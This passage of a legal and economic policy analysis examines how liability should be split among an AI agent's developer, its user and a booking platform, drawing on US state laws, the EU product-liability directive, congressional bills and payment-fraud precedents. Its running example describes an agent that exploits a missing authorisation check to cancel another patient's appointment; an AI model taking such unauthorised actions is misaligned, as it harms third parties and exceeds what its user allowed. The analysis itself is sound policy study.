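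A legislature could also limit how much of someone else's share a defendant has to cover. Under US securities law, some defendants cover an uncollectible share in proportion to their fault, but this can add no more than half of what they already owe. If that rule applied to both companies in the clinic example, the developer would add $7,500 and the platform $12,500, and the patient would still recover everything. In the kidnapping example, the deployer would pay $15,000 instead of $90,000, and the victims would go without most of their compensation. The limit therefore works well only when the uncollectible share is small.

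The exception also applies to users, which seems to be a mistake. If the agent developer is a bankrupt start-up and the clinic user owns a house, the patient could collect $50,000 from the user: his own $20,000 share plus the developer's $30,000. The hazardous-waste exceptions are a poor precedent for making a private person who wanted a doctor's appointment pay the developer's share. Making only deployers jointly liable would still achieve the proposal's main purpose.

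Nguyen and colleagues accept that their exception could slow down smaller AI companies, and that it doesn't help when blame passes only to the victim, as it did in 23 records. The exception protects the patient when the user can't pay, but it doesn't change how the juror divided the blame, so it doesn't help users with money. If a juror shifts the agent's 20% to such a user, the developer can pay the patient and then recover the user's larger share from him.

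Jury instructions might address the blame more directly. The participants learned only that the AI could not bear fault. A judge could also tell jurors to consider whether each company took reasonable care over how the AI would behave, and not to treat the user as a substitute for the software. Nobody has tested whether this would change the percentages of fault jurors assign.

### Putting the platform on the verdict form

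None of the four scenarios had a careless platform as a defendant. The data-loss victim came closest, because he ran the server on which the AI acted. When the AI was excluded from the division of fault, participants assigned him 41% on average. This suggests that jurors will readily blame whoever runs a system badly. But he was also the one seeking compensation, and jurors may judge a victim's carelessness towards himself differently from a clinic's carelessness towards a patient.

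A verdict form can easily include a third careless party. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla, on Autopilot, hit a highway barrier in California whose crash cushion had been out of order since an earlier collision. Trellis' *Special Verdict Form* from his family's lawsuit calls for jurors to assign separate percentages to Tesla and to Caltrans, the state's road agency, with all shares totaling 100%. Tesla settled before a jury could complete the form.

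A new experiment could use the clinic example with a blameless patient and three defendants. It would need to vary one fact at a time, at random. Some participants would read that the booking system lacked the check, and others that it had a reasonable check that the agent got around. The versions would also vary whether the user asked for the earliest appointment or told the agent to move him up the list, and whether the agent had a setting that requires approval. Comparing the groups would show whose share shrinks when the platform's grows.

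Another group should divide the fault without the AI as an option, as a real jury would. If its percentages matched those of participants who first blamed the AI and then had to reassign that blame, leakage would matter less than it seems to. A further group should get a form without the platform, to show who is assigned the platform's share when the patient has sued only the user and the developer.

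This would take a much larger sample. If the agent was blamed in about 37% of records, as in the data-loss scenario, the researchers would need about 270 records in each group to get 100 that blamed it. Even then, a leakage rate of 27% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. They would also need some participants to deliberate in groups, which requires more people because six people who reach a verdict together produce one record instead of six.

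## Statutes that fix the split: California, Colorado and the European Union

The exception that Nguyen and colleagues propose would need a statute, and none of the three AI liability laws discussed here includes it. California has banned one defence, Colorado has set a rule for dividing fault in some discrimination cases, and the European Union has extended strict product liability to software. Only the European rules would give the clinic patient a new kind of claim.

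### California's banned defence

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, better known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

In the clinic example, the agent developer might otherwise have argued that the agent's own choice to cancel the appointment was a superseding cause, as a stranger's crime sometimes is. Courts would probably have rejected this argument anyway. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with it. The only attempt it cited was a failed one by Air Canada, in another country.

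TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an early version of the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. Under the final text, a defendant can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation or foreseeability, and offer evidence about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

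Neither the developer nor the user can rely solely on the defense that the agent did it. But the developer can tell the jury that the user ignored a warning or that the clinic's system lacked a basic check, and the user can say that he had no reason to expect a cancellation.

AB 316 bans the argument that the agent acted on its own, but it permits the argument that no reasonable developer could have predicted what the agent would do. The second argument is about foreseeability and relies on much the same facts, so a competent lawyer will use it instead. That argument is weak after the incidents of summer 2026 because of the evidence, not because of AB 316.

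The patient still has to prove her whole case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill didn't make it easier for plaintiffs "to prove their case". The statute also doesn't change how much she can collect, which still depends on California's rule of joint and several liability for economic losses.

AB 316 also doesn't stop jurors from shifting the agent's share of the blame to the user.

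The ban doesn't cover the platform. The clinic and its software supplier didn't develop, modify or use the agent, so they may still argue that it acted autonomously. That argument shouldn't help them much, since their system needed an authorisation check whoever sent the cancellation. But it is odd that the ban covers a private person who wanted a doctor's appointment but not the supplier that left out the check. If the clinic had used its own AI system to approve cancellations, and the patient alleged that this system had also caused her loss, the ban would apply to the clinic too.

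### Colorado's rule on relative fault

Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. A federal lawsuit had already led to a pause in enforcement, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Section 6-1-1707 of the new law requires courts to allocate fault between developers and deployers "based on their relative fault for the violation". The section covers only lawsuits under state anti-discrimination law in which an automated system materially influenced an important decision about someone's access to something like a job, a loan or health care. A deployer must be a person doing business in Colorado.

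The clinic patient can't use it. Nobody discriminated against her, and the user was booking an appointment for himself, so he isn't a deployer. The law also excludes "routine scheduling", but only if it is low-stakes and doesn't materially affect access to a service, so cancelling a sick person's specialist appointment might not qualify.

The section would cover a different claim against the same clinic. Suppose the clinic buys software that ranks patients for scarce appointments, and the software moves disabled patients down the list. One of them loses $100,000 and sues both the clinic and the software's developer. If the court finds the clinic 60% at fault and the developer 40%, they owe $60,000 and $40,000. The section doesn't create joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits, and Colorado already limits most defendants to their own share. If the developer is bankrupt,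 the patient probably collects only the clinic's $60,000.

The developer is liable only to the extent that the clinic used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed, configured or contracted for. A developer that sold a tool for sending reminders would not be liable under this section if the clinic used it to rank patients.

The law also restricts contracts between the two companies. If the clinic had agreed to cover all of the developer's discrimination damages, that clause would be void to the extent that it covered the developer's own acts. This rule does not apply if the developer provided the required documentation and the customer used the system in a way the developer never intended. Both companies can still buy insurance.

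These rules could be a useful model for consumer agents. Developers regularly advertise agents for making bookings, so a developer would struggle to argue that booking a clinic appointment was an unintended use. A ban on indemnities would also stop the developer from using its terms of service to recover its share of the damages from the user.

But a legislature couldn't just replace "deployer" with "user", because the section doesn't assign a share of the loss to a careless website. A court that had to divide the whole loss between the user and the developer, keeping their 20 to 30 ratio, would assign $40,000 to the user and $60,000 to the developer. If the user had no money and liability were several, the patient would collect $60,000, compared with $80,000 when the platform pays its half. She could still sue the platform separately under ordinary law, but then two sets of percentages would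 apply to one loss.

### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product-liability rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers strictly liable, even to victims who didn't buy the product, so the clinic patient could sue the makers of an agent she had never used.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) notes that American courts have usually treated standalone software as a service. Under European Union law, by contrast, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or on the supplier's servers, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Information isn't a product, so neither the contents of an e-book nor bare source code counts as one.

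Both the agent and the clinic's booking software are therefore products, and both could be defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses, how other products likely to be used with it could foreseeably affect it, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. An agent that cancels strangers' medical appointments seems to fail that test, as does a booking system that lets any customer cancel anyone's appointment.

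The supplier of the booking software might argue that it sells a calendar rather than a safety device. That would be a good argument for software sold to gyms, but it is weaker for software sold to specialist clinics, where a lost appointment can foreseeably delay treatment.

The directive also makes proof easier, which was one of the patient's main difficulties in the United States. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If technical complexity still makes it too hard for her to prove the defect or its link to her injury, the court must presume whichever she can't prove, as long as she shows it is likely. The developer can try to rebut the presumption.

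Manufacturers can argue, among other defences, that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, although member states may limit this defence. It would be hard to use for an agent released after the incidents of 2026, and would have almost no chance of succeeding for a missing authorisation check.

### When the rules start

The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write them into national law by the same date (EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*).

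The patient's claim depends on her country meeting that deadline, because she can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If it missed the deadline, she would have to rely on its older law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allowed, and she might have a claim against the state for the delay.

The start date could also put the two products under different rules. An agent released in 2027 falls under the new rules, but the clinic may still be running booking software that its supplier released in 2019. A substantial modification counts as a new release, even if it arrives as a software update, though a minor bug fix presumably doesn't.

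### What damage counts

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. The claimant can recover the financial losses that follow from any of these. The clinic patient's worsened illness is a personal injury, so she can recover her treatment costs and lost wages.

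If she stayed well but lost a $100,000 contract, she could recover nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. She would have to rely on national negligence or contract law.

A claim over a lost gym place would fail under the same limit. Missing a class isn't an injury, and a place on a waitlist isn't property in the relevant sense. The agent deleted a record, but that doesn't count because the gym used the record to run its business. If an agent wiped someone's private photographs, the cost of restoring them would count, though there would probably be no such cost if the owner had a free backup.

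### Several makers and other people's mistakes

If the agent and the booking software are both defective and both caused the injury, their makers are jointly and severally liable under Article 12. National law governs contribution between them.

Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. The user's 20% share therefore doesn't reduce the patient's claim, whether or not the user has any money. If national courts divided the cost between the agent developer and the software supplier in a ratio of 30 to 50, the developer would bear $37,500 and the supplier $62,500. They could try to recover the user's part from him if he had been careless.

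The rule exists because the victim can't control how many other people made mistakes, while a maker can at least investigate or sue those people, or insure against their mistakes. The directive's preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness in a product, which is close to what the agent did to the booking system. The supplier therefore couldn't tell the patient to collect part of her loss from whoever found the flaw.

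The result can be harsh when the new rules cover only one maker. Suppose the booking software dates from 2019 and the agent from 2027. The agent developer, at 30% fault, has to pay the patient the full $100,000. The supplier's missing check counts as a third party's omission, so it doesn't reduce what the developer owes. The developer can pursue the supplier and the clinic only as far as national law allows. If the dates were reversed, the supplier would pay first.

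The clinic is not a manufacturer merely because it uses the software, and neither is the user. The patient could still sue either of them under other laws, including the GDPR in the clinic's case.

### The exemption for free software

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. "Free" here also means that people may use, change and redistribute the code. Supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial activity even if no price is charged, as the privacy association IAPP (2024) notes.

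The exemption matters when a user connects a model to an open-source framework such as OpenClaw. If volunteers supply the framework noncommercially, the patient has no claim against them under the directive. She can still claim against a commercial model developer, but must show that the model itself was defective. The developer will argue that the model was reasonably safe and that the framework should have asked for approval. If a court agrees, nobody on the agent's side is liable under the directive, and the booking software's supplier has to pay the full $100,000.

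A company that builds the same framework into a paid booking agent can't use the exemption. It is the manufacturer of the whole agent, including the free parts, so it has a reason to check the framework's default settings before selling the agent.

The directive also lets a larger manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm. The patient can still sue the small firm, because their contract can't take away her claim. Colorado voids some contracts that move liability between companies, but the EU permits this one because it protects the company less able to pay.

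### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, no federal statute divided this kind of loss. Several proposals would, at least in part.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The clinic cancellation looks like a clear case, but it would be less clear if the user had told the agent to remove another patient, because the developer would argue that the user intended the action. The draft is about frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so a small developer's agent might fall outside it.

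The bill's sponsors describe it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, so states could add protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The two main rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, also leave stronger state laws in place. They mainly concern evaluating and blocking dangerous models, which wouldn't compensate the patient.

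Representative Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, has a separate draft liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by agents. It fits the patient's position better than most proposals, which focus on an AI company's own customers.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, goes furthest in dividing liability between developer and deployer. It would apply product liability to AI, so a developer could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer could be liable for modifying or misusing the system, but could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

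If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the deployer can then seek reimbursement, though a claim against an insolvent company is worth little. This rule is sensible for a business that chose a cheap foreign supplier, but it would be a bad one for the clinic user, who could owe the developer's $30,000 as well as his own $20,000. The bill appears to treat users separately from deployers, and a legislature copying it should make that explicit.

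Other proposals bear on only part of the problem:

- **The AI AGENT Act.** Senator Mark Warner's bill would require large platforms to admit authorised consumer agents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A platform it covered would have more need to repair its flaws, because it couldn't simply ban the agents that found them.
- **The White House framework.** In March 2026 the administration recommended that states not hold developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models (Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*). This could protect a developer whose user ordered an attack. It shouldn't protect one whose agent broke a rule while doing a lawful errand.
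- **The model state bill on frontier AI.** Besides joint and several liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026) wants to void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto another business. Each company's final share would depend on its actual contribution to the harm.

### Who pays first

The table applies the three enacted texts and the AI LEAD Act to the patient's physical injury, assuming she can prove what each one requires.

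| Text | Who pays her first | Who can recover from whom | Who is left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, AB 316 | Any liable defendant she chooses, under existing state law | Defendants from each other, under existing state law | The platform, which isn't subject to the ban |
| Colorado, section 6-1-1707 | Nobody, because this isn't a discrimination case | In cases it covers, contracts can't shift a company's own fault | Private users and outside websites |
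| EU, Directive 2024/2853 | The maker of either defective product | Makers from each other; from the user or clinic only if national law allows | The user, the clinic and non-commercial open-source developers |
| AI LEAD Act (bill) | The developer, or a deployer if the developer can't pay | A deployer that took the developer's place, from the developer | Probably the user, and the platform unless its software counts as AI |

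The American texts are weakest on the platform's liability. Their drafters mostly had in mind one company that makes an AI system, another that uses it, and a victim. In the clinic example, a third company owned the system that the agent exploited. A court can still hold that company liable for negligence, but none of these American texts contains a rule for weighing the missing authorisation check against the agent's exploitation of it.

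The EU directive covers the software supplier, but it doesn't set percentages either. It determines who has to pay the patient, while 27 national laws govern how the makers divide the cost among themselves. This is a clear improvement for the patient, who no longer has to wait for them to agree on the split or lose money because the user is broke. An agent developer's final cost for the same cancellation could still depend on which country's courts hear the claim for contribution.

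## What happened when payment losses were moved

California's ban is less than a year old, and the Colorado and European rules haven't started yet, so nobody can tell whether any of them makes developers or platforms more careful. Changes to payment rules offer better evidence. In 2015, US card networks made merchants pay for some fraud that banks had been paying for. In 2024, a British regulator made the firms at both ends of a bank transfer share the cost of scams. Researchers can compare results before and after each change, but the evidence is imperfect because each rule applied to nearly everyone at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

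### The chip-card rule of 2015

The magnetic stripe on a payment card holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip generates a new code each time, which makes copying almost useless, but only if the merchant's terminal can read chips. Many other countries switched to chips in the 2000s, often because their governments pushed for it, but the United States did not.

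In 2011 and 2012, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard announced a new rule for in-person fraud, to start on 1 October 2015. Until then, the bank that issued the card had generally borne the loss. Chicago Fed's *The U.S. Migration to EMV* (2015) summarises the change as moving liability to whichever side still relied on the stripe. The Kansas City Fed, another regional arm of the US central bank, sets out the cases:

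| Card has a chip | Terminal reads chips | Who bears the loss from a counterfeit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Merchant |
| No | Yes | Bank |
| No | No | Bank |
| Yes | Yes | Bank |

Only the rule in the first row was new, but it gave both merchants and banks a reason to upgrade. A merchant could avoid the loss by installing a chip terminal, and a bank that issued chip cards could pass its losses to any merchant without one. Petrol stations had until October 2020 to upgrade. Cardholders were mostly protected throughout, because federal rules limit their losses from unauthorised payments if they report them promptly.

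### Chips spread faster than fraud fell

In 2015, less than 5% of in-person card payments in the United States used a chip in both the card and the terminal. By 2022, the share was nearly 90% for credit cards and ordinary debit cards. The liability rule probably caused much of the increase, since American banks and merchants had gone years without adopting the technology and then adopted it quickly around the deadline. But other countries reached even higher shares, and some of them used government mandates, so shifting liability isn't the only way to get chips adopted.

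The effect on fraud is less impressive. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018), in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016*, found that counterfeit-card fraud fell by 14% in the first year, from $3.05 billion to $2.62 billion. They warn against inferring much from two years of data. The Kansas City Fed's longer series covers only debit cards, and its results differ between Visa, Mastercard and Discover, where customers traditionally signed for a purchase, and smaller networks such as STAR, where they traditionally entered a PIN.

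| Counterfeit fraud per $100 spent in person | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN | 3.2 cents | 4.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 9.1 cents |

The rate fell by almost half on the PIN networks but ended where it had started on the others. Australia and France had rates of about 0.1 cents in 2021.

One likely reason is that chip cards still had a magnetic stripe. Criminals could copy the stripe with a device hidden in a cash machine or fuel pump, and put the data on a card with a deliberately damaged chip. A chip-reading terminal would then often read the stripe instead. The bank generally bore that loss, so a merchant with such a terminal had little financial reason to refuse the card.

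The US networks also didn't require a PIN, though many other countries had. Fraud with lost or stolen debit cards on Visa, Mastercard and Discover nearly tripled between 2015 and 2021, from 1.6 to 4.5 cents per $100. The liability rule had rewarded one precaution but did little to encourage the others.

It did move the losses. By 2021, in-person debit fraud on those three networks cost merchants 7.9 cents per $100, banks 4.3 cents and cardholders 2.5 cents. The cardholders' share had grown even though their legal protections hadn't changed, and the Kansas City Fed could not establish why.

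### Whether the fraud moved online

A chip doesn't protect a purchase where the customer types in a card number, and at first sight criminals seem to have simply moved to such purchases. Gerdes and colleagues found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

Some of that rise came from the growth of online shopping. The fraud rates that Gerdes and colleagues report imply that remote spending grew by about 11%. If the fraud rate had stayed the same, that growth would have raised remote fraud to about $3.8 billion. The remaining $0.8 billion of the rise is close to the amount by which in-person fraud fell. That fits displacement, but it could also be a coincidence, because remote fraud was already increasing before the rule began.

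Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, gives a reason to doubt that the chip rule pushed much fraud online. The remote fraud rate for debit cards on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks rose by 2.6 cents per $100 in the two years before the rule and by less than 2 cents in the two years after it, whereas many other countries had seen a surge after they adopted chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because in-person fraud was still fairly easy, and that American firms already had better tools against online fraud. If so, a more effective chip rule might have pushed more fraud online.

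Merchants were already generally liable for remote fraud, so any criminals who moved online did so because security was weaker there, not because nobody was liable for the losses.

### The UK's equal split

In the scams covered by the British rule, victims send the money themselves, for example because a caller pretending to be their bank tells them to. Before the rule, Britain had a voluntary code for reimbursing these victims. In 2023, firms that had signed the code reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses, while other firms reimbursed 17%, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026). The firm that held the scammer's account generally paid nothing.

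Since 7 October 2024, the victim's own payment firm has had to reimburse him, normally within five business days, and can then recover half from the firm that received the money. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) explains that receiving firms needed a financial incentive because they provide the accounts that fraudsters use. The main limits are:

- **The cap.** Firms need not reimburse more than £85,000 per claim.
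- **The excess.** The sending firm may deduct up to £100.
- **Gross carelessness.** A firm can refuse a customer who showed a "significant degree of carelessness", for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment. The firm has to prove it. Neither this exception nor the excess applies to a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the fraud.
- **Scope.** The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or ordinary disputes with a seller.

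Suppose a scammer takes £10,000. If the sending firm applies the full £100 excess, the victim gets £9,900 back, and the sending and receiving firms each pay £4,950. If the sending firm waives the excess, it pays the extra £100 alone. Neither firm can reduce its half by showing that the other was more careless.

### Reimbursement, losses and conduct

The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms reimbursed 88% of the money lost in eligible claims during the first 18 months, or £316 million. They rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been too careless. The 88% excludes claims that firms judged ineligible. Frontier Economics used a measure that includes them and found a smaller improvement, from 54% before the rule to 65% after it.

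Frontier Economics, which the regulator had hired to evaluate the policy, also found that losses from these scams in the first year were about 21% (£73 million a year) below their 2023 level. It counted each scam by the date it happened and compared only those that victims reported within six months, so it could say little about investment scams, which victims often discover much later.

The best evidence that the rule caused some of this fall comes from differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to their size, cut their rates by between 52% and 94%. The five that had received the least cut theirs by at most 23%, and some made no cut. Firms with unusually high rates often improve anyway, and some of these were catching up with controls that others already had. But such large falls at all five are hard to attribute to chance, and firms' own accounts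 also point to the rule. One firm that had never signed the voluntary code said its chief executive had ordered a review because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment" that followed.

Other things changed too. More firms began checking whether the name a customer entered matched the name on the account, although the largest banks had done this since 2020. Firms also said they were responding to more sophisticated scams and wanted to keep their customers' trust. Frontier Economics therefore treats the rule as a significant cause of the fall but doesn't claim to know exactly how much of the fall it caused.

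There is little sign that customers became reckless once they could expect a refund, but this evidence is weakened by the fact that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed. One firm used the carelessness exception to reject more than a quarter of its claims, while others never used it. The Payment Systems Regulator planned to consult on clearer guidance in December 2026 and to decide on changes in May 2027.

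### Scams outside the rule

Losses from international transfer scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several fairly stable years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the regulator settled the rule. Most of the people Frontier Economics interviewed thought scammers had at least partly moved to payments the rule doesn't cover.

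This could change whether the policy appears worthwhile. Frontier Economics puts firms' extra costs at £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If scams that take longer to come to light fell at the same rate as the others, the benefit grows by £18 million. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the policy was worthwhile, because scams would probably have increased without it.

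Newer figures are less encouraging. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that bank-transfer scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. (The match with the regulator's reimbursement total is a coincidence.) The figure is from the trade body UK Finance, which includes scams outside the rule and has counted scams when firms close the claim. Frontier Economics used the delay between scam and closure to explain a similar rise in 2025, but that explanation is less convincing now. Even if a claim closed in June 2026 had taken 18 months to surface, the scam would date from December 2024, after the rule began.

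The rule also leaves out the companies through which scammers find their victims. UK Finance says two-thirds of these scams begin on technology platforms (Computer Weekly, *UK Finance ‘shocked but not surprised’ by rise in fraud*, 2026). Banks have an interest in making that point, but the Payment Systems Regulator has also called for technology and telecoms companies to do much more.

### A chip-card rule for the clinic

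Under a similar rule for agents, the platform would need an authorisation check on cancellations, and the agent developer would need to make its agent ask before cancelling anything. If only one side had taken its precaution, the other would pay the patient's whole $100,000.

A tester could easily verify the platform's precaution by opening two accounts and trying to cancel a booking made on one from the other. The developer's precaution would be harder to define. An agent could comply with the rule by asking for approval without showing whose booking it was. The developer would then escape liability without protecting anyone, much as merchants could install chip terminals that still accepted a copied magnetic stripe.

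The clinic example also falls in the table row where neither side has upgraded, because the system lacked the check and the agent didn't ask. Card networks left that loss with the bank, which was already paying it, but in the clinic case no one was already paying. A legislature would have to choose who pays by default, and that choice would decide the case regardless of how careless each side had been.

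### An equal split for the clinic

Under the British approach, the clinic could pay the patient within days and recover $50,000 from the agent developer. Nobody would need to argue over the agent's logs or persuade a jury that the platform was 50% at fault and the developer 30%. The British results also suggest that liability can change how a firm behaves even when it has no relationship with the victim, which was true of the receiving firms and is true of the agent developer here.

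The drawback is that a careful platform would pay as much as a careless one for each incident. If an agent got past a sound authorisation check with a stolen password, the clinic would still owe half. The clinic would benefit from good security only by having fewer incidents.

The exception for carelessness doesn't work well when a user's AI agent harms someone else. In a bank-transfer scam, the careless customer and the victim are the same person, so refusing a refund puts the loss on someone who could have prevented it. In the clinic example, refusing compensation would punish the patient for the user's carelessness. Any contribution from the user would have to be a separate payment to the two companies.

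### Where harm from agents might move

When a bank blocks scammers, they look for another route because they want the money. An agent that can't cancel a stranger's appointment has no such motive, though it may look for another way to finish its task. Users are more likely than agents to displace the harm. If liability leads commercial developers to add approval steps or raise prices, some users will switch to a free framework that acts without asking and whose volunteer maintainers can't pay for the damage it causes.

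Harm could also concentrate on platforms the rule doesn't cover. If only large booking services had to pay, they would add authorisation checks while small clinics kept their old software. Counting incidents only at the large services would then make the rule look successful but miss any harm that had moved to the clinics, just as a study of in-person card fraud alone would miss fraud that had moved online.

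### What payment firms have in common

Payment firms are much easier to organise than the parties in the clinic example. The 23 firms that supplied data to Frontier Economics handle about 95% of these British transfers. They know each other and follow the same scheme rules, and most could absorb the new costs. Card networks also have contracts that let a bank charge a loss back to a merchant. The loss is a sum of money that both sides can see in their records.

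The clinic, the user and the developer may never have heard of one another. The user may have no money, the agent's framework may have no company behind it, and the parties could argue for years over how much the missed appointment worsened the patient's illness. Large model developers and booking-software suppliers could agree on a shared scheme, since they are identifiable and mostly solvent. But a patient harmed by a volunteer-built agent at a clinic that built its own booking page would still have to sue.

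## Which split makes each party take care

The payment rules suggest that firms spend more on prevention when losses move to them. They don't show which split is best, because that depends on what each party's precautions cost and how much harm they prevent. By the usual economic test, liability works well if it leads each party to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and to skip any that costs more, even if it would have helped a particular victim.

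### The cheapest avoider of harm

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought courts spent too much effort looking for fault. According to Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he wanted the law to minimise the total of three costs: accidents and the effort of avoiding them, losses that fall on people badly placed to bear them, and the running of the legal system. He proposed making the "cheapest cost avoider" strictly liable, whether or not that party had been careless.

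It isn't always obvious who that is. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) breaks the idea into several parts, including who can reduce the risk most cheaply, who can cut back on the risky activity most cheaply, and who can best bear the loss. In the clinic example, these are probably three different parties. The software supplier can add the authorisation check, the user can phone the clinic instead of sending an agent, and a large agent developer can bear a $100,000 loss more easily than either.

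Herbosch and Haykel both think the developer can generally prevent harm at the lowest cost, because it controls the agent's training and safeguards. But they mainly compare developers with users. Neither considers a website with a missing check, which could change which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

### One year at the clinic

Suppose that if nobody takes care, there is a 10% chance each year that an agent cancels a patient's appointment and causes the $100,000 loss. The expected loss is $10,000 a year. Each party has one precaution available:

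- **Platform:** an authorisation check on cancellations costs $1,000 a year and cuts the chance to a tenth of what it was.
- **Developer:** a safeguard in the agent costs $3,000 and cuts the chance to four tenths.
- **User:** approving the agent's actions costs $2,000 in time and attention, and halves the chance. (The clinic's agent users count as one person here.)

These effects multiply, so the platform and the user together cut the chance to a twentieth. The total cost is what the parties spend on care plus the remaining expected loss.

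| Who takes care | Cost of care | Yearly chance of loss | Expected loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Platform | $1,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Developer | $3,000 | 4% | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| User | $2,000 | 5% | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Platform and user | $3,000 | 0.5% | $500 | $3,500 |
| Platform and developer | $4,000 | 0.4% | $400 | $4,400 |
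| Developer and user | $5,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| All three | $6,000 | 0.2% | $200 | $6,200 |

The total cost is lowest if the platform adds its check and the others do nothing. Once the check is in place, the developer would spend $3,000 to prevent another $600 of expected loss, and the user would spend $2,000 to prevent $500.

### When each party pays a fixed share

Now suppose the law makes each party pay a fixed percentage of any loss, however careful it was. The British equal split for scams works roughly like this. A party with share *s* takes a precaution only if

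*s* × (expected loss prevented) > cost of the precaution.

The platform's check costs $1,000 and prevents $9,000 of expected loss, so the platform adds it only if its share of the loss exceeds about 11% (1,000/9,000). If nobody else takes care, the developer does so only if its share exceeds 50%, and the user only if theirs exceeds 40%.

The split used so far, with 20% for the user, 30% for the developer and 50% for the platform, passes this test. The platform saves $4,500 by spending $1,000. The developer would save only $1,800 by spending $3,000, and the user only $1,000 by spending $2,000, so neither acts. But if the user and the developer each bore 45% and the platform 10%, the platform would save only $900 and would not add the check. The user would start approving the agent's actions, because his share of the $5,000 reduction in losses would be $2,250, more than the $2,000 he would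 spend. The total cost would then be $7,000 instead of $2,000.

*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes the same problem for two firms that dump waste at one landfill. If the firms are strictly liable and share the bill in proportion to their waste, each dumps too much, because the other pays for part of the extra damage.

One solution is to charge each party for all the harm it could have prevented by itself. In the clinic example, if none of them took care, the platform would owe $9,000 a year, the developer $6,000 and the user $5,000. These charges add up to $20,000, twice the expected loss. Ordinary damages can't reach that total because the patient is entitled only to what she lost, though a regulator could collect the rest as fines.

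### Why negligence can do better

Under negligence, a platform that takes enough care pays nothing. A court that sets the standard correctly requires the check from the platform and nothing from the developer or the user. A platform without the check is then the only party at fault and faces the whole expected loss of $10,000. It can avoid that liability by spending $1,000 on the check, so the 11% threshold no longer matters.

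Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, found that several kinds of liability rule lead two injurers to take efficient care, assuming courts have complete information. Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, concluded that several of the rules courts use to divide damages are inefficient.

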